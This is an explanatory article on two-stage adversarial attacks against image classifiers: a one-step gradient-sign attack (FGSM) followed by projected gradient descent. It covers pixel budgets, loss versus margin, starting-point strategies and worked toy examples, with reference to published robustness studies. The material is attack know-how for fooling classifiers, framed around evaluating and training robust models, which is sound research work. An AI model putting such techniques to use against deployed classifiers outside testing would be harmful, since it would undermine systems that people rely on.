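# Two-stage adversarial attacks on image classifiers: a one-step gradient attack followed by iterative loss maximisation

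## What the attack sets out to do

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. After they add a noise pattern multiplied by 0.005, the network labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

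The pattern added to the picture looks like static but is computed from the network's own gradients. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), reports that random noise causes an error only a small fraction of the time, while noise computed from the gradients causes many errors. A two-stage attack is one way to compute this noise. It takes a single large step to find a promising altered picture, then many small steps to increase the classifier's error.

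### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, x, with one value for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel, all between 0 and 1. From this list the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit and written z_k for class k. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out:

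p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier returns the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. A softmax probability is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the classifier is right, since in the airliner example the classifier gave the wrong class a probability of 99%.

Let y be the correct label and p_y the probability the classifier gives it. The cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, is 0 when p_y is 1 and grows without limit as p_y falls towards 0. It can be called the "true-label loss" because it depends on p_y whichever label the classifier returns. The margin is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit, and it is positive exactly when the classifier mislabels the image.

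Loss and margin usually rise together, but not always. In *Sequential Difference Maximization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) give the scores for two altered versions of one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes. The correct class is number 4, and no pixel value differs from the original by more than 8/255.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the correct class (4) | 1.438 | 2.864 |
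| Highest wrong-class logit (class 6) | 1.036 | 3.367 |
| Margin | −0.402 | 0.503 |
| Probability of class 4 | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of class 6 | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| True-label loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Label returned | 4 (correct) | 6 (wrong) |

Version A has the higher loss, and the classifier still gets it right. Rewriting the loss in terms of logit differences explains why:

L = log(1 + Σ_{k≠y} exp(z_k − z_y))

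Probability on any wrong class adds to the loss, whereas the margin depends only on the most probable wrong class. In version A, eight classes share almost half the probability, but none is close to being the top prediction. In version B, the same eight classes hold less than 8%, and class 6 has most of the rest.

With ten classes, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct label, because the correct class has more than half the probability. If the loss is above log 10 (about 2.30), the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have more and the label is wrong. Both versions have losses between these two values, where the label can be right or wrong, so a tester has to check the label or the margin to know whether an attack worked.

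The phrase "raising the wrong-label loss" has two readings, and only one describes a two-stage attack. The classifier already mislabels version B as class 6, when the correct label is class 4. The attack raises the loss measured against class 4 from 1.057, which further lowers the probability of that class. In the other reading, the loss is measured against class 6, where it is −log 0.5745, or about 0.55. Raising that loss would lower the probability of class 6 and might make the classifier choose class 4, which would undo the attack.

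*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of more than 100 attack implementations, notes that an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer lowers the loss against that label instead of raising the loss against the correct one. It also writes the untargeted attack with the opposite sign, as minimising a function that is large when the classifier is right. When reading attack code, it helps to check which convention it follows before concluding that a loss is moving the wrong way.

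### The gradient, and who can compute it

An attack changes the picture to raise the loss while the weights θ stay fixed. Training uses the same loss and much the same calculus, but changes θ to lower the loss on fixed pictures. Mądry and Kolter make this comparison in their slides, where they note that the gradient methods used to find good weights can also find a bad perturbation.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry for each pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. A small increase in the value raises the loss if the entry is positive, and a small decrease raises it if the entry is negative. The gradient describes how the loss changes near the current image and may be a poor guide for images further away.

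Computing this gradient exactly requires the model's architecture and weights, so the attack is white-box. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines white-box attacks as those by someone with full knowledge of the system. It says the main reason to study them is to test systems against worst-case adversaries. Few criminals know this much about the system they attack or work this carefully. In one case NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked and blurred images, with no sign of optimisation.

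Tests of a defence should still assume a white-box attacker. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) cite the cryptographic principle that a defender should not rely on keeping a system's design secret. They add that robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not the reverse.

### The pixel budget

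Without a limit, the attacker could replace the pig with a photograph of an airliner. The usual limit is a pixel budget, ε, the most that any pixel value may change. In symbols, |x'_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every value i, where x is the original picture and x' is the altered one. The largest single change is called the L-infinity norm of the perturbation, and the set of pictures within the budget is called an L-infinity ball. This ball is shaped like a box because each value can move anywhere within ε of its original, regardless of the others. Values must also stay between 0 and 1, which narrows the range for very dark and very bright pixels.

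Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) lets the attack change every value at once by up to eight grey levels in either direction. A value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in all. If they all lie between 8 and 247, the budget allows 17^3072 storable pictures, a 3,780-digit number that is far too large for anyone to check them one by one.

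The attack should change the image only slightly, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), use the image's precision to judge what counts as slight. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that size. Changes nearly that small can fool real networks. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, mislabel pictures by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of at most one grey level.

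At 8/255 the argument from precision no longer applies, and the budget is justified instead by the expectation that people should still see the same object. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance measures perceived similarity perfectly. Carlini and colleagues go further and call limits of this type highly limited as a model of real threats. They still use these limits because they are precise, and because a model that fails within them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. The reverse does not follow, since a model that withstands every change of up to eight grey levels may still misclassify an image after a small rotation.

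### The smallest change or the largest error

With a loss and a budget in hand, the attack becomes a constrained maximisation. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every i

Biggio and Roli's history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017), poses the same problem with the margin in place of the loss. No one can solve either version exactly for a network of realistic size, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the box and following the gradient may lead to a low one. An attack therefore returns the highest loss it found, which may be below the maximum. A mislabelled picture inside the box proves that the model is vulnerable at that point, but a failed search is only weak evidence that no such picture exists.

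A minimum-change attack instead looks for the smallest δ that makes the classifier wrong, however narrowly. Suppose the nearest misclassified version of a picture is three grey levels away. A perfect minimum-change attack stops there, where the wrong class barely outscores the right one. A maximum-loss attack with a budget of 8/255 can use the other five levels to increase that lead.

Both aims go back to the start of the modern literature. NIST traces them to two groups that worked independently in 2013. Szegedy's group minimised the change to the image, while Biggio's maximised the classifier's confidence in its error.

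The terminology varies between papers. Cinà and colleagues refer to "MinNorm" and "FixedBudget" attacks. Biggio and Roli call the fixed-budget aim "maximum-confidence", while *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) calls it "minimum-confidence". These two terms mean the same thing, because confidence in a wrong class goes up as confidence in the correct one goes down.

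*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses "strong" for adversarial examples that fool a model with high confidence and need only a small perturbation. This combines two aims that are better kept separate for a two-stage attack. Here, a strong example is one with a high true-label loss within a fixed perturbation budget, even if a smaller change would also have fooled the model.

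In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, put online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues gave an early reason for testers to seek high-confidence errors. They attacked two-class systems, such as detectors of malicious PDF files, and observed that a defender can stop an attack that only just crosses the decision boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. A high-confidence error is harder to correct this way. An image classifier with ten classes has no single threshold to shift, but an image that has barely crossed a boundary may well cross back after a small change to the model.

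The claim that no picture in this box fools the model is about the worst case, which random trials are bad at finding. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Maximising the loss directs the search towards pictures that are likely to fool the model.

Once a classifier has mislabelled a picture, however, raising the loss further does not increase the number of errors on that model. The iterative steps can add errors only on pictures that the model still labels correctly after the first step. For the other pictures, the main benefit of these steps is that pictures mislabelled with high confidence tend to fool other models as well, as *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) reports.

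Some researchers prefer to test models with attacks that look for the smallest successful change. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that a single run of such an attack gives the model's accuracy under attack at every budget, because it finds the smallest successful change for each picture, while a fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also argue for this approach in *Adversarial Frontiers*, because the model that looks more robust at one budget can look less robust at another.

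That is a good reason not to rank models on one value of ε, but a weaker reason to give up maximum-loss attacks, because the two searches are closely related. The 2021 method even includes a fixed-budget search, since it looks for a confident error within its current budget and then adjusts the budget. A perfect search for the largest margin within a budget would succeed on exactly the pictures whose smallest successful change fits that budget. Maximising cross-entropy loss does not guarantee this, because the picture with the highest loss in the box may be one that the classifier still labels correctly, like version A, even when the box also contains a mislabelled picture with a lower loss.

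The best-known defence, adversarial training, also uses this maximisation. It involves attacking a model during training and updating its weights on the attacked images, with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues write it as min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)], where E is the average over the data, the inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training.

A two-stage attack begins that inner maximisation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that should raise the loss. The classifier often mislabels the resulting image already. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then starts from that image, taking many smaller steps to raise the loss further and returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes FGSM as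 quick but limited by a fixed step that leaves much of the range unexplored, and PGD as reaching a higher loss by computing more gradients.

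## The first stage: one gradient step

Maximising the loss over the box of allowed images is hard because the loss has many peaks there. Very close to the original image, however, the loss is almost linear. FGSM extends this linear approximation to the whole box and finds the perturbation that maximises it, which is easy to compute.

Write g_i for the gradient entry of pixel value i. After a perturbation δ the loss is roughly:

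L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + Σ_i g_i δ_i

The attacker can influence only the sum. Since the budget limits each pixel value separately, the attacker can also choose each δ_i separately. If g_i is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. Either way the pixel adds ε|g_i| to the loss. If g_i is exactly zero, moving the pixel gains nothing and FGSM leaves it alone. Together these choices give:

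x' = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

The predicted rise in loss is ε Σ|g_i|. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the method with this argument. Its best-known example, reprinted in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), is an image of a panda that the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labelled a gibbon after each pixel value changed by about one grey level. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that the step takes little compute because it needs only one call to back-propagation, the routine that computes gradients during training.

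FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a pixel that barely affects the loss moves as far as one that affects it a lot. An L-infinity budget limits only the largest change, so moving the minor pixels less would not let the others move further. The survey also describes a variant, the fast gradient value method, that steps along the gradient itself. It suits a limit on the total size of the change better than a limit on each pixel.

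### Valid pixels and chosen labels

A full step can push a pixel value below 0 or above 1, where no image file can store it, so attack code clips the result. Kurakin and colleagues' formula cuts each value back to the range that satisfies both the budget and the limits of the image format. The clipped picture is still the best one under the straight-line assumption, because each pixel has gone as far as it can in the useful direction. Very dark and very bright pixels can contribute less, and a completely black pixel with a negative gradient contributes nothing.

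To aim for a particular wrong label t, the attacker measures the loss against t and steps downhill:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, t))

Code for the targeted attack differs from the untargeted version in the label and the sign. Changing only the sign makes the classifier more accurate, and changing only the label drives it away from the target. Kurakin and colleagues used targets because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related, so an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which gave errors such as a dog labelled as an aeroplane, but they used many small steps rather than one.

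### A linear example

An example classifier sorts four-pixel images into two classes. Its margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values, minus 0.10. A positive margin means an error, so brightening a pixel with a positive weight helps the attacker. The attacker's budget is ε = 0.1.

| Pixel | Weight | Original value | Value after FGSM | Added to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
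| 2 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

The original picture has a margin of −0.10, so the classifier labels it correctly. FGSM adds 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.14, which raises the margin to 0.04 and changes the label. Of the 16 ways to move all four pixels by exactly 0.1, only this one makes the margin positive. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also 0.1, would add 0.108, which also changes the label but raises the margin to only 0.008.

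With two classes and a linear margin, FGSM finds a picture with the highest loss in the box, because the loss rises whenever the margin does. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* demonstrates this with a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. An FGSM step of 0.25 raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With more than two classes, FGSM may miss the highest loss even on a linear model, because usually no single perturbation aligns with the weights of every wrong class at once.

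Real pictures have far more than four pixels. Suppose a linear model takes the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and its margin weights have an average absolute value of only 0.01. With ε = 8/255, FGSM shifts the margin by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. Each pixel contributes only a tiny amount, but the contributions add up because they all shift the margin in the same direction.

Random noise has much less effect in the same model. If each value goes up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, and the weights are all of size 0.01, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is about 0.017. FGSM's shift is about 55 times as large, which is the square root of 3,072, the number of inputs. Its advantage over noise therefore grows with the number of pixels, which explains why a perturbation too faint to see can fool a classifier when random noise of the same strength almost never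 does. FGSM's shift is ε times the number of inputs times the average weight size, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs only if the weights do not shrink as inputs are added.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen to them. In its early tests, a network mislabelled 89.4% of FGSM images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.25, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Another network mislabelled 87.15% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1. Neither budget is directly comparable to 8/255. The MNIST budget is about 64 grey levels, which the paper defends because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them. The CIFAR-10 experiment rescaled the pixel values before the attack, so its 0.1 is in different units. Comparing published budgets therefore requires checking the range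 of the pixel values first.

### Where the straight line ends

In their lecture notes, Mądry and colleagues heavily discourage using FGSM for attack or defence. The method uses the gradient at the original image to predict how the model behaves across the whole neighbourhood, and they explain that this prediction is often wrong.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured how far off the prediction is. Many networks consist of units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Such a network is piecewise linear, so the logits change in a straight line within one piece, and the slope jumps at the border to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every border on the line between two pictures, and ran it on the lines from test pictures to FGSM versions that the network labelled differently.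 These lines crossed many pieces, and more than lines of equal length in random directions, whereas the straight-line assumption requires both ends to lie in the same piece. The gradient at the start differed from the gradients along the way by more than 250% on average.

All of these FGSM images fooled the network anyway. The step succeeds if the loss is high enough where the step ends, even if the prediction was wrong about how the loss changes along the way or how much it rises. Because the sample included only successful attacks, the experiment cannot show how often curvature makes the step fail.

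Sotoudeh and Thakur consider their result a refutation of the theory that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They also found up to five times fewer linear pieces in networks trained to resist attacks, which seems to be the opposite of what the theory predicts. But how straight a function is doesn't determine how steep it is. Halving every weight in the four-pixel model leaves it linear and halves the effect FGSM can have on it. A robust network can likewise be both straighter and flatter, which makes the FGSM prediction more accurate and the predicted gain smaller.

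On a curved loss, the most awkward failure for a two-stage attack is an overshoot. Suppose the classifier mislabels a picture moved three to five grey levels along the FGSM direction but labels it correctly again at eight. A full step with a budget of eight jumps over the mislabelled region, so the step fails. A larger budget makes the jump longer, and Kurakin and colleagues found that the accuracy of Inception v3 under FGSM hardly fell as the budget rose to 32 grey levels.

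The step can also leave the picture unchanged. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that when a classifier gives the correct class a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original picture. A tester should count unchanged pictures before recording them as resisted attacks.

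### How far to step, and what to do with the misses

A shorter step sometimes succeeds where the full one overshoots. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes searching along the sign direction for a smaller successful change once FGSM has found one. The same search can also find a successful change when the full step fails. The attacker computes the gradient once, tries steps of two, four, six and eight grey levels, and keeps the image with the highest loss. The extra trials need only the network's output.

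The length of the step also affects what the second stage can do. A full step moves nearly every pixel value to the edge of its range, which puts the image at a corner of the box. If the later steps are 2/255 long, a pixel that FGSM moved the wrong way needs eight of them to reach the opposite edge. After a half step it needs only six, but the predicted rise in loss from the first stage is half as large.

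Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that Croce and Hein designed to set its own step size, takes a first step of 2ε, twice the budget, and then projects the result back into the box. When the attack starts from the original picture, this produces exactly the FGSM picture. This common evaluation tool therefore already begins with a full FGSM step, although nobody calls it a two-stage attack. Croce and Hein chose long early steps to explore the box before shorter ones refine the best picture found.

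The factor of two matters if the attack starts from a random point. If ε is eight levels, a pixel that starts five levels below its original value and moves up by ε ends only three levels above it. A step of ε therefore may not reach the edge of the allowed range, while a step of 2ε always does. *Fast is better than free* (2020) notes this limitation of a step of ε in its own training method. R+FGSM, an attack devised to get past certain defences, also adds random noise and then takes a single gradient step.

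After the step, the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly need the second stage most. Leaving them out would be a serious mistake in a robustness test, because they would count as robust after a single gradient step. The attacker can continue from the FGSM picture if its loss has risen, or return to the original and try a shorter step or another starting point if the loss has fallen. Auto-PGD applies a similar rule throughout the attack. It stores the picture with the highest loss so far, including the original, and returns to it whenever it shortens its steps.

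Whether to keep attacking the pictures that FGSM has already caused the classifier to mislabel depends on the purpose of the attack. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly and FGSM makes it mislabel 500 of those. A tester who wants the robust accuracy can set those 500 aside and use the remaining computation on the other 400, but an attacker who wants high-confidence errors has to continue with all 900.

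### Random starts and output-diversified starts

Sources differ on where PGD starts. *Rethinking Classifier and Adversarial Attack* (2022) lists it among the attacks that start from a random point near the original, while Mądry and colleagues' lecture notes start it from the original itself. When PGD starts from the original, its first step is a short FGSM step. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) similarly describes two-step PGD as one FGSM step that provides the starting point for another.

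FGSM from the original picture always gives the same result, so repeating it is pointless. With random starts, the attacker can run the whole attack several times and keep the best outcome. The starting pictures differ from one another in thousands of pixels, but the classifier's output is almost the same for all of them. In the linear model with 3,072 inputs, choosing each pixel value uniformly at random from its allowed range typically shifts the margin by about 0.01, whereas FGSM shifts it by 0.96.

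Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks*, saw this in a real network and proposed a remedy, output-diversified initialisation (ODI). It spreads the starting points out by their logits. For each restart, ODI does the following:

1. Pick a random picture in the box and a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Multiply each logit by its class weight and add the results.
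3. Take two gradient-sign steps of size ε that raise this sum, returning to the box after each.
4. Start PGD, or another attack, from the resulting picture.

The two steps resemble FGSM, but they raise a random combination of logits, whereas FGSM raises the loss on the true label. One restart may push a picture towards "cat" and away from "ship", and the next may do the opposite. Some restarts push the picture towards the correct class, because ODI is not meant to fool the classifier at this point.

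On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 0.376 with random starts and 6.406 with ODI. The gradients also differed more with ODI. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.672, compared with 0.900 for random starts.

Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published defences at 8/255, with 20 restarts of 20 PGD steps each. ODI lowered accuracy more than random starts did on all six. The difference was between 0.84 and 4.5 percentage points on five of them, while on the sixth, feature scattering, accuracy fell from 56.49% to 39.52%. With only one run per image, ODI did worse than a random start, but it overtook random starts as restarts accumulated. The exact settings hardly mattered, as average accuracy on their test network stayed between 44.42% and 44.47% for two to 16 ODI steps.

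In 2020 ODI took first place on public leaderboards for attacks on three well-known robust models. On one of them, Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, a tuned version brought accuracy down to 43.99%, against 44.03% for the previous best attack. The improvement was negligible, but ODI used 3,200 gradient steps per picture, while the earlier attack used 180,000. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* describes a later attack, A³, which keeps ODI's steps but chooses the direction from perturbations that have already worked on other pictures.

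### Whether the starting point still matters

More recent tests show little difference between starting at the original picture and starting at a random point near it. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) ran PGD for seven steps both ways, and the model kept 43.2% accuracy with a random start and 43.27% without one.

Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, tested the same choice inside AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks that starts with Auto-PGD. They tried different combinations of its parts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Models M1 to M3 were robust networks from a public ranking, while M4 relies on gradients that mislead the attacker. The figures below are the percentages of test images for which the attack found an adversarial example.

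| Model | Auto-PGD, original start | Auto-PGD, random start | Full AutoAttack, original start | Full AutoAttack, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| M2 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| M3 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 42.0 |
| M4 | 64.3 | 65.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 |

On the robust models, the random start changed the outcome for the full sequence by at most one picture (0.1 percentage points), and on M3 it made Auto-PGD slightly worse. Melis and colleagues conclude that the effect is negligible and inconsistent. They caution that they used few models and one dataset. They also fixed the random seed, so a difference of three pictures may be due to chance.

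This result is to be expected from Auto-PGD in particular, because its first step of 2ε moves every pixel to an edge of the box, wherever the pixel began. The random start then matters only through its effect on the signs of the first gradient, and Tashiro and colleagues' similarity of 0.900 suggests that first gradients from different random starts point in nearly the same direction. The ablation is therefore good evidence that AutoAttack does not need random starts, but weaker evidence about attacks that take short steps from the beginning. It also does not cover ODI, whose starting points differ far more.

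Benchaira and Cherif (2026), in *SA-FGSM*, argue the opposite, that gradient attacks get stuck because they start in the wrong place. Their method first looks for a promising region with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse image so that it can escape a local peak, and then finishes with a gradient step. On robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, *SA-FGSM* reports an average success rate of 83.6%, against 51.9% for a group of attacks that includes FGSM, PGD and Auto-PGD. Including plain FGSM pulls the group's average below the rate of its best attack, so the 32-point gap does not measure the advantage over Auto-PGD. The 83.6% is also remarkably high compared with the 32.2% that the full AutoAttack achieved on M1, a robust network with one of the architectures that Benchaira and Cherif attacked. The training differed and the budgets may have too, but a tester should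 reproduce the result at a matched budget before replacing a gradient start with an annealing search.

For robust models whose gradients are informative, one FGSM step is a reasonable start, and a more elaborate one is likely to add little. One exception is ODI's 17-point gain on feature scattering, a defence that Croce and Hein found unusually sensitive to step length. Its accuracy under PGD was 66.79% with steps of a quarter of the budget, but 57.31% with steps of twice the budget. They compare such long steps to an "informed random search", which helps when a defence has made the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient methods. So if a result moves by several points when only the starting point changes, that is a reason to distrust the gradients and to run more varied attacks before calling the model robust.

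## The second stage: raising the loss within the budget

The second stage applies FGSM repeatedly in small steps, computing a new gradient for each one because the gradient changes quickly as the image changes. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, measured this change on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, using a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.025. In a network adversarially trained at a budget of 0.2, the first two gradients had an average cosine similarity of 0.198, so a single step of a quarter of the budget changed most of the gradient's direction. In a network adversarially trained at 0.1, the average similarity was 0.758.

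### The algorithm

The attacker has the original picture x, its correct label y, the budget ε, a step length α and a number of steps T. Write v for the current image, which is the first-stage image at the start. The second stage then runs as follows:

1. Store v as the best image so far.
2. Compute the gradient of the true-label loss at the current image, g = ∇L(θ, v, y).
3. Move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient sign: u = v + α · sign(g).
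4. Project u onto the box around the original picture. For each pixel value, the new v_i is min(x_i + ε, 1, max(x_i − ε, 0, u_i)).
5. If the loss at the new v is higher than the stored image's loss, store v instead.
6. Go back to step 2 until T steps are complete, then return the stored image.

Projection moves an image to the nearest allowed image. The allowed images form a box, so this means clipping each pixel value separately. Suppose a pixel value started at 100 and FGSM moved it to 108, the limit of a budget of eight grey levels. If the next step adds two, projection returns the value to 108, but if it subtracts two, the value becomes 106 and projection does not change it.

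Storing the image with the highest loss matters because a step can lower the loss when the gradient changes along the way. Storing it adds almost no computation, since the network already computes the loss when finding the next gradient. A tester who wants to count errors should also check the label at every step and keep any image that the classifier mislabels. As the CIFAR-10 example with versions A and B showed, the classifier may still correctly label the image with the higher loss.

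### From the basic iterative method to PGD

Kurakin and colleagues introduced this loop in 2016 as the "basic iterative method". It starts from the original picture and moves each value by one grey level per step. For a budget of ε grey levels, they ran it for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller, which gives 10 steps for a budget of eight and 20 for a budget of 16. They chose this rule by trial, so that pixels could reach the edge of the box without making the experiments too slow. Because each step was a whole grey level, an ordinary image file could store every intermediate image. Attacks with fractional steps have to round their result, and the tester should check the label again after rounding.

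Mądry and colleagues recognised the loop as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimisation with constraints. It is called "descent" even though the attack raises the loss, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. According to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the practical difference between PGD and the loop is that PGD runs again from many starting points in the box. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls PGD the standard benchmark for testing defences.

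The loop keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, for the same reason as FGSM. *Rethinking PGD Attack* compared this with stepping along the raw gradient. After seven steps from a random start, the test model's accuracy was 1.45 percentage points higher under the raw-gradient attack than under the signed one.

It is unclear who invented the exact method of taking a full FGSM step and then running PGD from the result, but similar methods exist. In *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks*, Chang, He and Li (2018) aimed to make strong adversarial examples with only as much computation as two FGSM runs. They take an FGSM step and then a second signed step from the resulting image. Unlike PGD, the second step moves towards a nearby image whose class probabilities differ as much as possible from those of the FGSM image, regardless of the correct label.

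The published formula measures the difference as the cross-entropy between the two outputs. With the first output fixed, this is lowest when the outputs are identical, so the gradient at the FGSM image is zero. A signed step from there leaves the image unchanged unless the code first shifts it slightly or also differentiates the first output.

*Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the full two-stage attack. It chains attacks so that each one starts from the image the previous one produced, and one illustration shows FGSM followed by PGD and then an attack on the margin. A genetic algorithm searches for the strongest chain. For white-box attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the chain it found left out FGSM and used three iterative attacks of 50, 25 and 125 steps. The chain found for fooling other models did include FGSM.

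Chaining itself seems to help a little. Mao and colleagues compared their chain with a set of attacks that run separately and pool their successes, each option using 800 gradients per picture. The chain lowered the accuracy of seven defended networks by 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points more. The two options used slightly different attacks, which may explain some of this gap. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* made a closer comparison and also found that continuing from the previous stage's image works better than starting again from the clean picture. But both results involve stages that maximise different losses, so they don't show that an FGSM start makes PGD stronger.

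### A two-pixel example

A small example shows what the second stage can add. A classifier has two classes, and the attacker can change two pixels. Let a and b be the changes, each between −1 and 1, so the budget is one unit. The margin is:

M(a, b) = −0.3 + a + 0.4b − 0.8ab

The original picture is at (0, 0), where the margin M is −0.3 and the classifier labels it correctly. With two classes, the probability of the correct label is 1/(1 + e^M), so raising the true-label loss is the same as raising M.

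The gradient of M is (1 − 0.8b, 0.4 − 0.8a). At (0, 0) it equals (1, 0.4), so FGSM raises both pixels by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The margin there is 0.3, and the classifier mislabels the image. But FGSM has moved the second pixel the wrong way, because raising b increases M only while a is below 0.5, and FGSM computed its only gradient at a = 0.

The second stage uses steps of 0.5. At (1, 1) the gradient is (0.2, −0.4), so the step leads to (1.5, 0.5) and the projection brings the first pixel back to 1. The next three steps lower b while a stays at its limit. The table compares this attack with PGD started from the original picture, also with steps of 0.5.

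| Gradients computed | Two-stage attack | Margin | PGD from the original | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | −0.3 | (0, 0) | −0.3 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 0.3 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.2 |
| 2 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 0.7 | (1, 0) | 0.7 |
| 4 | (1, −0.5) | 0.9 | (1, −0.5) | 0.9 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 1.1 | (1, −1) | 1.1 |

The second stage lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.43 to 0.25 and raises the loss from 0.85 to 1.39. No allowed image has a higher loss. When one pixel is fixed, the margin is linear in the other, so its maximum lies at a corner of the box, and the other three corners have lower margins of 0.3, −0.1 and −2.5.

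PGD reaches the same corner with the same number of gradients, and the two attacks are at the same point after the second gradient. The extra strength here comes from recomputing the gradient, and the FGSM start contributes nothing. This is consistent with the larger tests of PGD and Auto-PGD, in which the starting point had little effect, although one toy example isn't enough to establish this for real networks.

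### The wrong label and the wrong box

In the same example, the second stage undoes the first if the attacker measures the loss against the predicted class instead of the true class. The classifier already returns the wrong class at (1, 1), so raising the loss against that class lowers M. The next three steps go to (0.5, 1), (0, 1) and (−0.5, 0.5), with margins of 0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. The classifier labels the last image correctly again.

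If the code keeps the same wrong label, three more steps take the attack to (−1, −1), where the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 92%, compared with 57% on the original picture. If the code looks up the predicted label again before every step, the attack instead alternates between (0, 1), which the classifier gets wrong, and (−0.5, 0.5), which it gets right. Whether the attack appears to succeed depends on whether the number of steps is even or odd.

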